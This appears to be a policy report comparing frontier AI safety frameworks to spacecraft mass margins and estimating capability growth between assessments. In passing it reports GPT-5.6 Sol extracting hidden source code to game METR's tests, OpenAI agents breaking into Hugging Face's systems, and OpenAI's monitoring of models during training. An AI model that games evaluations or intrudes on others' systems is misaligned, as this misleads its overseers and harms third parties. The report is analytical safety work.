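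Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer, or tests at every twofold increase. Spacecraft margins shrink as a design matures because it has less growth left. A finished AI model, however, is often the starting point for more training, and the consequences of missing a threshold get worse as models improve.

### A forecast instead of a number

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists where the company fell short in the first year. Its most recent tests were three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need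 quantitative predictions in the future.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it ran full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It measured those improvements in calendar time because it could not estimate their effect more precisely.

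Anthropic had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques, rather than keep a fixed gap below the threshold. The argument had to leave "headroom" in case someone modified or stole the model in the following months. It also had to include a forecast, which Anthropic called informal, of how much test results would improve before the next round of testing.

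The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the argument was good enough. They had to tell the board before deploying a model, but no longer needed its approval for new tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. This is similar to a control board releasing margin in small amounts, except that the officer had no reliable measure of how much margin was left.

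This version was stricter in that Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it, so an unclear result led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic could use temporary safeguards until the full ones were ready. Without adequate security, it would pause training any model of equal or greater ability.

Unclear results became more common. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway, as it had promised to do for all new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Applying a safeguard before the threshold is crossed provides a buffer, even if nobody can say how large the buffer is.

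### What version 3 kept

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July. It keeps a regular schedule but has neither the fourfold interval nor the requirement to show that a model will stay below a threshold until the next tests.

Anthropic now promises to "publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Each report covers test results, safeguards and the remaining risk for all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be about seven months old when the next report is due.

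Extra analyses partly fill that gap. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than the models whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so the company decides when an analysis is required.

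Crossing a threshold no longer leads to an automatic pause. Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry and reports whether it meets them. It commits to delay only for highly capable models, and only in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all the relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic hasn't yet matched their level of risk reduction. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

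The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for it.

Version 3.4 suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with less demanding safeguards. These would restore some early warning.

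### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. A buffer had to cover the growth between tests. It would have needed to be more than sixfold, but the company didn't give a size.

The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the buffer but not the intervals. It defines capability thresholds called critical capability levels (CCLs) and sets an "alert threshold" below each one to "flag when a CCL may be reached before" the next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is close to a growth allowance, because it should equal the growth expected between assessments.

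The time between assessments is no longer fixed, so an outsider can't work out how large the buffer needs to be. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses later versions only if their abilities have improved materially and it believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. To decide, it compares versions after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter versions of the warning tests.

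Google DeepMind can test more often or adjust the alert "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". It can also change the alert after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. Such a change is reasonable when a test has turned out too easy, but it also resembles trimming an allowance to improve a margin, so someone who doesn't benefit from the answer needs to check the reasons. If the alert stands, the usual response is a plan for stronger security and controls on how people can use the model.

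In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, which sit below some of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It uses them for risks that are already significant at those lower levels, not as a buffer for growth. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. This gives some protection if a test misses capability growth.

### OpenAI's framework and its rewrite

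OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the doubling rule. The new version uses automated tests backed by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A high score on the automated tests can prompt a closer look, but OpenAI doesn't say how far below a threshold that score should be.

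The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra, which was still in training, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Some of OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded in summer 2026 by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones.

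OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and it tightened controls while the evidence was still preliminary. This gave it some of the benefit of a buffer, but a buffer is meant to trigger action before a model reaches the threshold, and Astra may already have crossed it by then.

OpenAI also began closer monitoring between tests. Detectors now examine every step of a model's output during training and tests that involve tool use, and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule covers any model at least as capable as Sol, a model that preceded Astra, so monitoring starts before a model reaches Astra's level. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. It can catch a model misusing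 a new ability, but may not reveal an ability the model hasn't used.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said the new version would bring these safeguards together across training and release, but its announcement included no testing interval or buffer size.

### The European code of practice

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these company policies served as a foundation for laws including the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

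The code requires developers of the most advanced models to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. It must be appropriate to the risk, but the code doesn't set a figure.

This one margin covers several things that spacecraft engineers keep separate, such as expected growth and measurement error. Poor elicitation could use up most of it and leave little for growth, and readers couldn't tell this from the total.

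Developers must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training compute or wider access for users. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if further training, new tools or other changes materially undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. For their most capable models on the market, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it, and may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

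### The provisions compared

| Policy | Quantity buffered | Size | Evidence for the size | Change during training | Who may release it | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Effective compute below the threshold | 6 times | Not stated, except that it exceeds the 4-times interval | Fixed, possibly larger at higher levels | Board approves new tests | Pause unless security is ready |
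| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | Growth before the next tests | Not stated | Informal forecasts | Officer can limit further training | Chief executive and officer | Stronger safeguards, pause if security is inadequate |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | None stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and officer approve reports | Risk analysis, delay in some cases |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | Gap between alert and CCL | Not stated | Not stated | Adjustable to the rate of progress | Not stated in the assessment rules | Closer assessment and response plan |
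| OpenAI 2 (2025) | None stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Leadership decides on safeguards | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical |
| EU code (2025) | Risk, including later capability gains | "Appropriate", no figure | Developer must justify it | New tests at chosen trigger points | Developer, reporting to the AI Office | Reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |

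Of the six policies, only Anthropic's first has a number in the size column. None has a schedule that requires a buffer for each stage of development, as spacecraft schedules do.

### Why developers dropped the numbers

Anthropic's main technical reason is that testing is "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it needs. It also found that specific methods soon became outdated. This is a fair objection to the factor of six, which had little evidence behind it. But spacecraft engineers give an immature design a larger allowance, which they can set because they have records of earlier hardware. Anthropic had no comparable record in 2023, so any figure was partly a guess. Writing it down at least let people check and correct it later.

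Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent deadlines took time away from more thorough tests. Rushed tests can miss abilities, so the longer interval may have improved each result. It also gave fine-tuning and tools twice as long to improve between tests, and Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in the same revision. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of version 2.0, says the company drew on risk management in other high-consequence industries. In spacecraft engineering, a longer wait between measurements would justify holding more margin.

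Critics objected to the loss of precision. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates these policies, called version 2.0 a step backwards because it replaced specific commitments with more qualitative ones. Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's second framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. He still thought the new framework was more sensibly structured than the old one.

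Anthropic's reason for version 3.0 was competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, adds in his own post on version 3 that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic replied that if the promise was conditional, Anthropic could have said so from the start, and called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

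The text of version 1.0 mostly supports the critic. It described a substantial loosening of the rules only as a response to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote said that dangerous models at other companies didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, citing the need to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do little good, but that argument is about what to do at the threshold. A company can measure how close its model is to the threshold whatever its competitors do. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also allow competitors' models to affect their safeguards. Spacecraft engineers don't face this pressure on their mass limit, because a launcher's capacity doesn't rise when another company's satellite is overweight.

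Another objection is that developers largely make these judgements themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI also rely largely on internal judgement, since their own executives decide whether a model the company wants to release is far enough below the threshold. A spacecraft's mass control board, by contrast, includes the customer.

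## How much AI systems gain between one assessment and the next

Records of how quickly AI models improve cover only a few years and mix three kinds of growth. A model improves during training. After training, better elicitation can draw more capability from the same model. Within months, the developer usually has a newer model that starts from a higher level.

### Better elicitation of a finished model

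*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave an early estimate of how much a model can improve after its initial training. The paper reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that manages the model's work over many steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. It compares them by estimating how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If a web browser improves a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

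Most of the improvements surveyed in 2023 were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. One improvement could therefore have used up most of the sixfold buffer that Anthropic adopted that year. But each gain applied to particular benchmarks, and the gains from two improvements wouldn't necessarily multiply. Developers have since built many of these methods into their products, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much current models can still gain.

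Some recent gains are still very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The official harness, the program that connects the model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long.

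OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, which is a reason for caution.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games it doesn't publish. The Provider Adapter is a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations:

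| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 |

The same model scored at most 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in the other. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Scores in the second harness were close to 100 percent, so harder games might have shown a larger gain.

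None of this was growth in the usual sense, because OpenAI already used both settings in its products and customers could have had the higher ability from the day of release. An assessor who used only the standard harness would have missed that ability. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since it compares different companies' models under the same conditions. Safety assessors need to know how much a model can do, so the higher score matters more to them.

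Comparing scores from the two harnesses also exaggerates growth between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Of the apparent 92-point gain, 55 points came from the newer model and 37 from the harness.

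Changing the software doesn't always affect results this much. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a new system in January, it ran three models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. The length of tasks that each model could complete half the time barely changed, from 6 to 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 to 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 116 to 119 for o3. Large gains are probably more likely when the first set-up leaves out something the model relies on, such as its earlier reasoning.

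Finished models can also gain from more computing time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task in its standard hacking tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within this limit, and always solved the sixth when the limit was removed. In larger simulations, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefited most from the extra tokens, so a fixed limit may understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

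### Successive checkpoints of one model

AISI tested two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that the earlier checkpoint had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that the newer one had finished it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

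The difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18 percent of the time. The results from the second simulation make it more likely that the improvement was real. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one in April, though these may not be the same two that AISI tested.

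AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new release. We can't calculate a growth rate from its results because it didn't report how much training separated the checkpoints. The simulated networks were also easier targets than real ones, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, the checkpoints shared a product name, and a developer that tested only the first would have missed the gain.

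### From one generation to the next

Most published growth rates compare different models at release. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it:

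1. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies across such tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

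Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR and AISI describe the growth by its doubling time. The growth between two assessments is then:

Growth factor = 2^(time between assessments / doubling time)

The published doubling times lead to very different growth over six months:

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---:|---:|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 times |
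| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 times |
| AISI's fit to METR's data, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.7 times |
| AISI, hacking, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times |
| AISI, hacking, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times |

METR's rows use a 50 percent success rate, while the other two software and hacking fits from 2026 use 80 percent. In November 2025, AISI found a doubling time of eight months at both success rates. Adding Mythos Preview to AISI's fit of METR's data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0.

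The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. METR's January data give 131 days from 2023 but 89 days from 2024, and nobody can be sure which period the next year will resemble. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older tasks, it was 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations.

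These rates mainly reflect growth between model generations, but they also include some gains from better elicitation. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, so a newer model may benefit from better software as well as better training. AISI uses a fixed token limit and a simple scaffold, which exclude more of the gains from elicitation but understate what the models can do.

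Evidence from November 2026 suggests that growth has sped up. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own computer code, measured after the first stage of training. Log-perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting the code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The newer rate is based on less than a year of models, and a given fall in log-perplexity doesn't translate directly into a longer time horizon or better hacking ability.

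METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on a broad capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

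Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But the training dates alone suggest that a developer could train several new models between assessments six months apart. Three of the unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October.

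### Where the time horizon stops working

METR's January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest were estimates. The best models can do most of the long tasks, so small differences in a few results can change their horizons greatly. METR warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

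Cheating made the measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
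|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three results robust. The first and last differ by a factor of at least 24, which is about a year and a half of growth if horizons double every four months. A buffer based on time horizons would therefore depend more on the scoring rule than on any likely growth before the next test.

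METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models. That is reasonable for one model, but a trend can't predict the next jump in capability.

In November, METR published longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A growth rate measured on coding tasks may therefore be too high for research that depends on choosing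 good questions.

### Benchmarks and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on the writer Ramez Naam's website, objects more broadly that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, so they give far longer time horizons than real research work does. Naam adds that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

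OpenAI's own figures support him on the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed more than half the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR had estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the tasks that take a person about 12 hours. These results aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Success rates at OpenAI also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs its models.

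The growth rate is less clear. A rough version of METR's calculation treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fits a curve through their success rates. This gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, so the horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than on the software benchmarks.

At 80 percent, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is little growth. This agrees with Naam, but both figures come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. The safest reading is that agents have become much better at tasks they often fail, while the tasks they can do reliably remain short.

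These figures also combine different sources of growth. OpenAI's researchers changed models between March and October, and they may have learned to give agents better instructions and tools. They may also have assigned harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the growth. To find out why its success rate doubled, a developer would have to rerun the March model with October's tools.

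### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts of time horizons have mostly been too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50 percent horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

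By early March, METR had already estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Going from 5 to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and Opus 4.6 alone accounted for 1.3 of them. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump may have been smaller. METR's tasks could measure reliably only up to 16 hours, so they couldn't have shown whether Cotra's median of 24 hours was right.

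The forecast depended heavily on the choice of trend. Cotra started from a trend of horizons doubling a little less than twice a year, which would have given just under 20 hours, and raised the figure in case growth had sped up. METR published its 89-day doubling time two weeks later. At that rate, a horizon of five hours in mid-January would reach nearly 80 hours by the end of December.

METR made a more cautious forecast about GPT-5, judging that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape human control. Three and a half months after measuring GPT-5, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, up from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. It called the increase on-trend and the added risk low.

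That forecast succeeded, but the test was unlikely to detect a moderate error because the newer model's range was so wide, at 75 to 350 minutes. The low end is almost half below GPT-5's central estimate, and the high end is more than 2.5 times that estimate.

AISI's estimate of the hacking trend looked more precise. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Leaving out any one model changed the result only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. The narrow range shows how little the estimate depended on any one past model, which is little help in predicting how far the next model will depart from the trend. AISI doesn't treat the curve as a prediction, and it says these two models may be an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

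Epoch AI measures the same kind of surprise in months. On its index of hacking ability, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. A developer relying on that trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability about seven months too late, which is longer than a six-month assessment interval.

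## A growth budget for AI capability, worked through and tested

If a developer knows roughly how fast its models improve, it can start with the highest level of capability its safeguards can handle and work backwards to the test result at which it has to act. Spacecraft engineers do the same when they use a launcher's capacity to set a limit on basic mass at each review. None of the six AI policies compared earlier sets out a complete budget of this kind, though several contain parts of one.

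### The terms of the budget

| Mass budget | Capability budget |
|---|---|
| Basic mass | Ability measured in the latest tests |
| Mass growth allowance | Gains expected before the next tests, from further training and better elicitation |
| Predicted mass | Ability expected at the next tests |
| Mass margin | A further gap for jumps nobody forecast |
| Allowable mass | The most ability that the present safeguards can handle |

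If a developer measures ability by METR's 50 percent time horizon, the allowances multiply instead of adding up, because horizons grow by multiples. Counting in doublings lets the developer add them. The step from 1 hour to 8 hours is three doublings, which the developer can divide between allowance and margin much as an engineer divides kilograms.

Some published proposals already include a margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends one because risk estimates are uncertain and testing may not reveal everything a model can do. It would set the threshold for intolerable risk at roughly the "substantial" level, leaving a margin below the "severe" level.

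The EU's code of practice also calls for something close to an allowance. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and must justify it. They must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set their safety margin, which is how spacecraft engineers use growth records. These provisions don't explain how to turn the forecast into a margin, so a developer could forecast carefully and then pick an unrelated margin.

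### An eight-hour limit

Suppose a developer has good evidence that its safeguards are sufficient for models with a horizon of up to 8 hours, and it tests every six months. According to METR, an 8-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in 8 hours than to what an experienced employee could do in a day.

The developer has to act when a test result reaches:

Trigger = limit / 2^(time between tests / doubling time)

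If horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8 times in six months, so the trigger is 8 / 2.8, or about 2.8 hours. If they double every 89 days, they grow 4.1 times and the trigger is about 1.9 hours. The trigger also depends heavily on how often the developer tests:

| Time between tests | Trigger, four-month doubling | Trigger, 89-day doubling |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 6.7 hours | 6.3 hours |
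| 3 months | 4.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 12 months | 1.0 hour | 0.5 hours |

Frequent tests let a developer get closer to the limit before it has to act, and make the choice of doubling time less important. But a time horizon measurement typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, so a developer that tested every month would spend much of its time testing. Testing every three months looks like a reasonable compromise.

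The triggers in the table apply only if the developer can stop as soon as it sees the result. If training continues while testing takes two weeks and stronger safeguards take another two months, the budget for six-monthly tests has to cover 8.5 months of growth, and the trigger falls from 2.8 to 1.8 hours.

These growth rates come from comparing successive frontier models, so they suit a budget for a developer's whole line of models. A single released model won't double its horizon every four months, because its training is over.

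Anthropic's models allow a rough check of the two doubling times. In January 2026, METR gave Claude Opus 4 a horizon of 101 minutes. Opus 4.5, released about six months after Opus 4, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 3.2 times as long, between the factors of 2.8 and 4.1 implied by the two doubling times.

With an 8-hour limit, Opus 4 would have been below both triggers and Opus 4.5 above both. Anthropic would have had to act about two and a half months before it released Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. That warning would have come before the release but left little time to build new safeguards. This test covers only one developer over about nine months, and METR later corrected its method, so it is weak evidence that the budget would work in general.

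### Adding the rest of the budget

The 2.8-hour trigger covers only growth at the expected rate. A complete budget also needs an allowance for ability that the testers missed and a margin for surprises. The next table uses an invented half doubling for weak elicitation and one doubling for the margin:

| Step | Doublings | Horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measured ability | – | 1.0 hour |
| + Six months of growth | 1.5 | 2.8 hours |
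| + Weak elicitation | 0.5 | 4.0 hours |
| = Predicted ability | | 4.0 hours |
| + Margin | 1.0 | 8.0 hours |
| = Limit of the safeguards | | 8.0 hours |

In the complete budget, the trigger is 1 hour. The half doubling should cover only capability that testers have missed so far. The published growth rates already include some later gains from better elicitation, so adding those gains again would count them twice.

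The margin matters because ability can jump between tests. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two. With a four-month doubling time, eight months of progress is two doublings, which would take a model from just below the 2.8-hour trigger to 11 hours in two months, long before the next test.

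Under the complete budget, a model just below 1 hour would reach only 4 hours. If ordinary growth then resumed, it would reach 8 hours by the next test, leaving no allowance for weak elicitation. To cover the whole jump, the margin would have to be 1.5 doublings, which would lower the trigger to about 42 minutes.

A developer might reasonably object that this is too cautious. Forecasting AI Futures suggests the jump may be temporary, because Mythos Preview was apparently larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and Anthropic's internal benchmarks may exaggerate it. But a spacecraft's margin also covers events that may not happen again, so a margin for AI capability could cover a temporary jump too.

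### Weighing hardware and testing models

Engineers can weigh finished components and add their masses, but capability has no equivalent measure. A model may be excellent at writing code and poor at operating a computer through its screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to tasks such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

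Spacecraft engineers keep separate budgets for mass, power and memory, and the F-35 could run out of cooling while it still had electrical power to spare. An AI developer could likewise keep separate budgets for hacking, biological weapons and automated research, and act when the first one runs out. But the developer couldn't move unused allowance between budgets the way a project with a central mass margin can give kilograms saved on the battery to the structure, because a model's weakness in biology doesn't make its hacking skills less dangerous.

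Even on one measure, equal multiples may not be equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how task difficulty for AI varies with length. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

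This matters less for the 8-hour example, because its triggers of 1.9 and 2.8 hours are above the flat stretch. If safeguards were sufficient only up to 1 hour, the same calculation would put the triggers at about 14 and 21 minutes. A small improvement could then take a model from a few minutes to beyond both triggers, so the developer would need a larger allowance or a different test.

The measurements are also imprecise. METR's range for Opus 4 runs from 58 to 170 minutes, and the upper end equals the 2.8-hour trigger. A developer that used the upper end rather than the central estimate would have acted on Opus 4 instead of waiting for Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. Harder tasks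 help narrow the range. When METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

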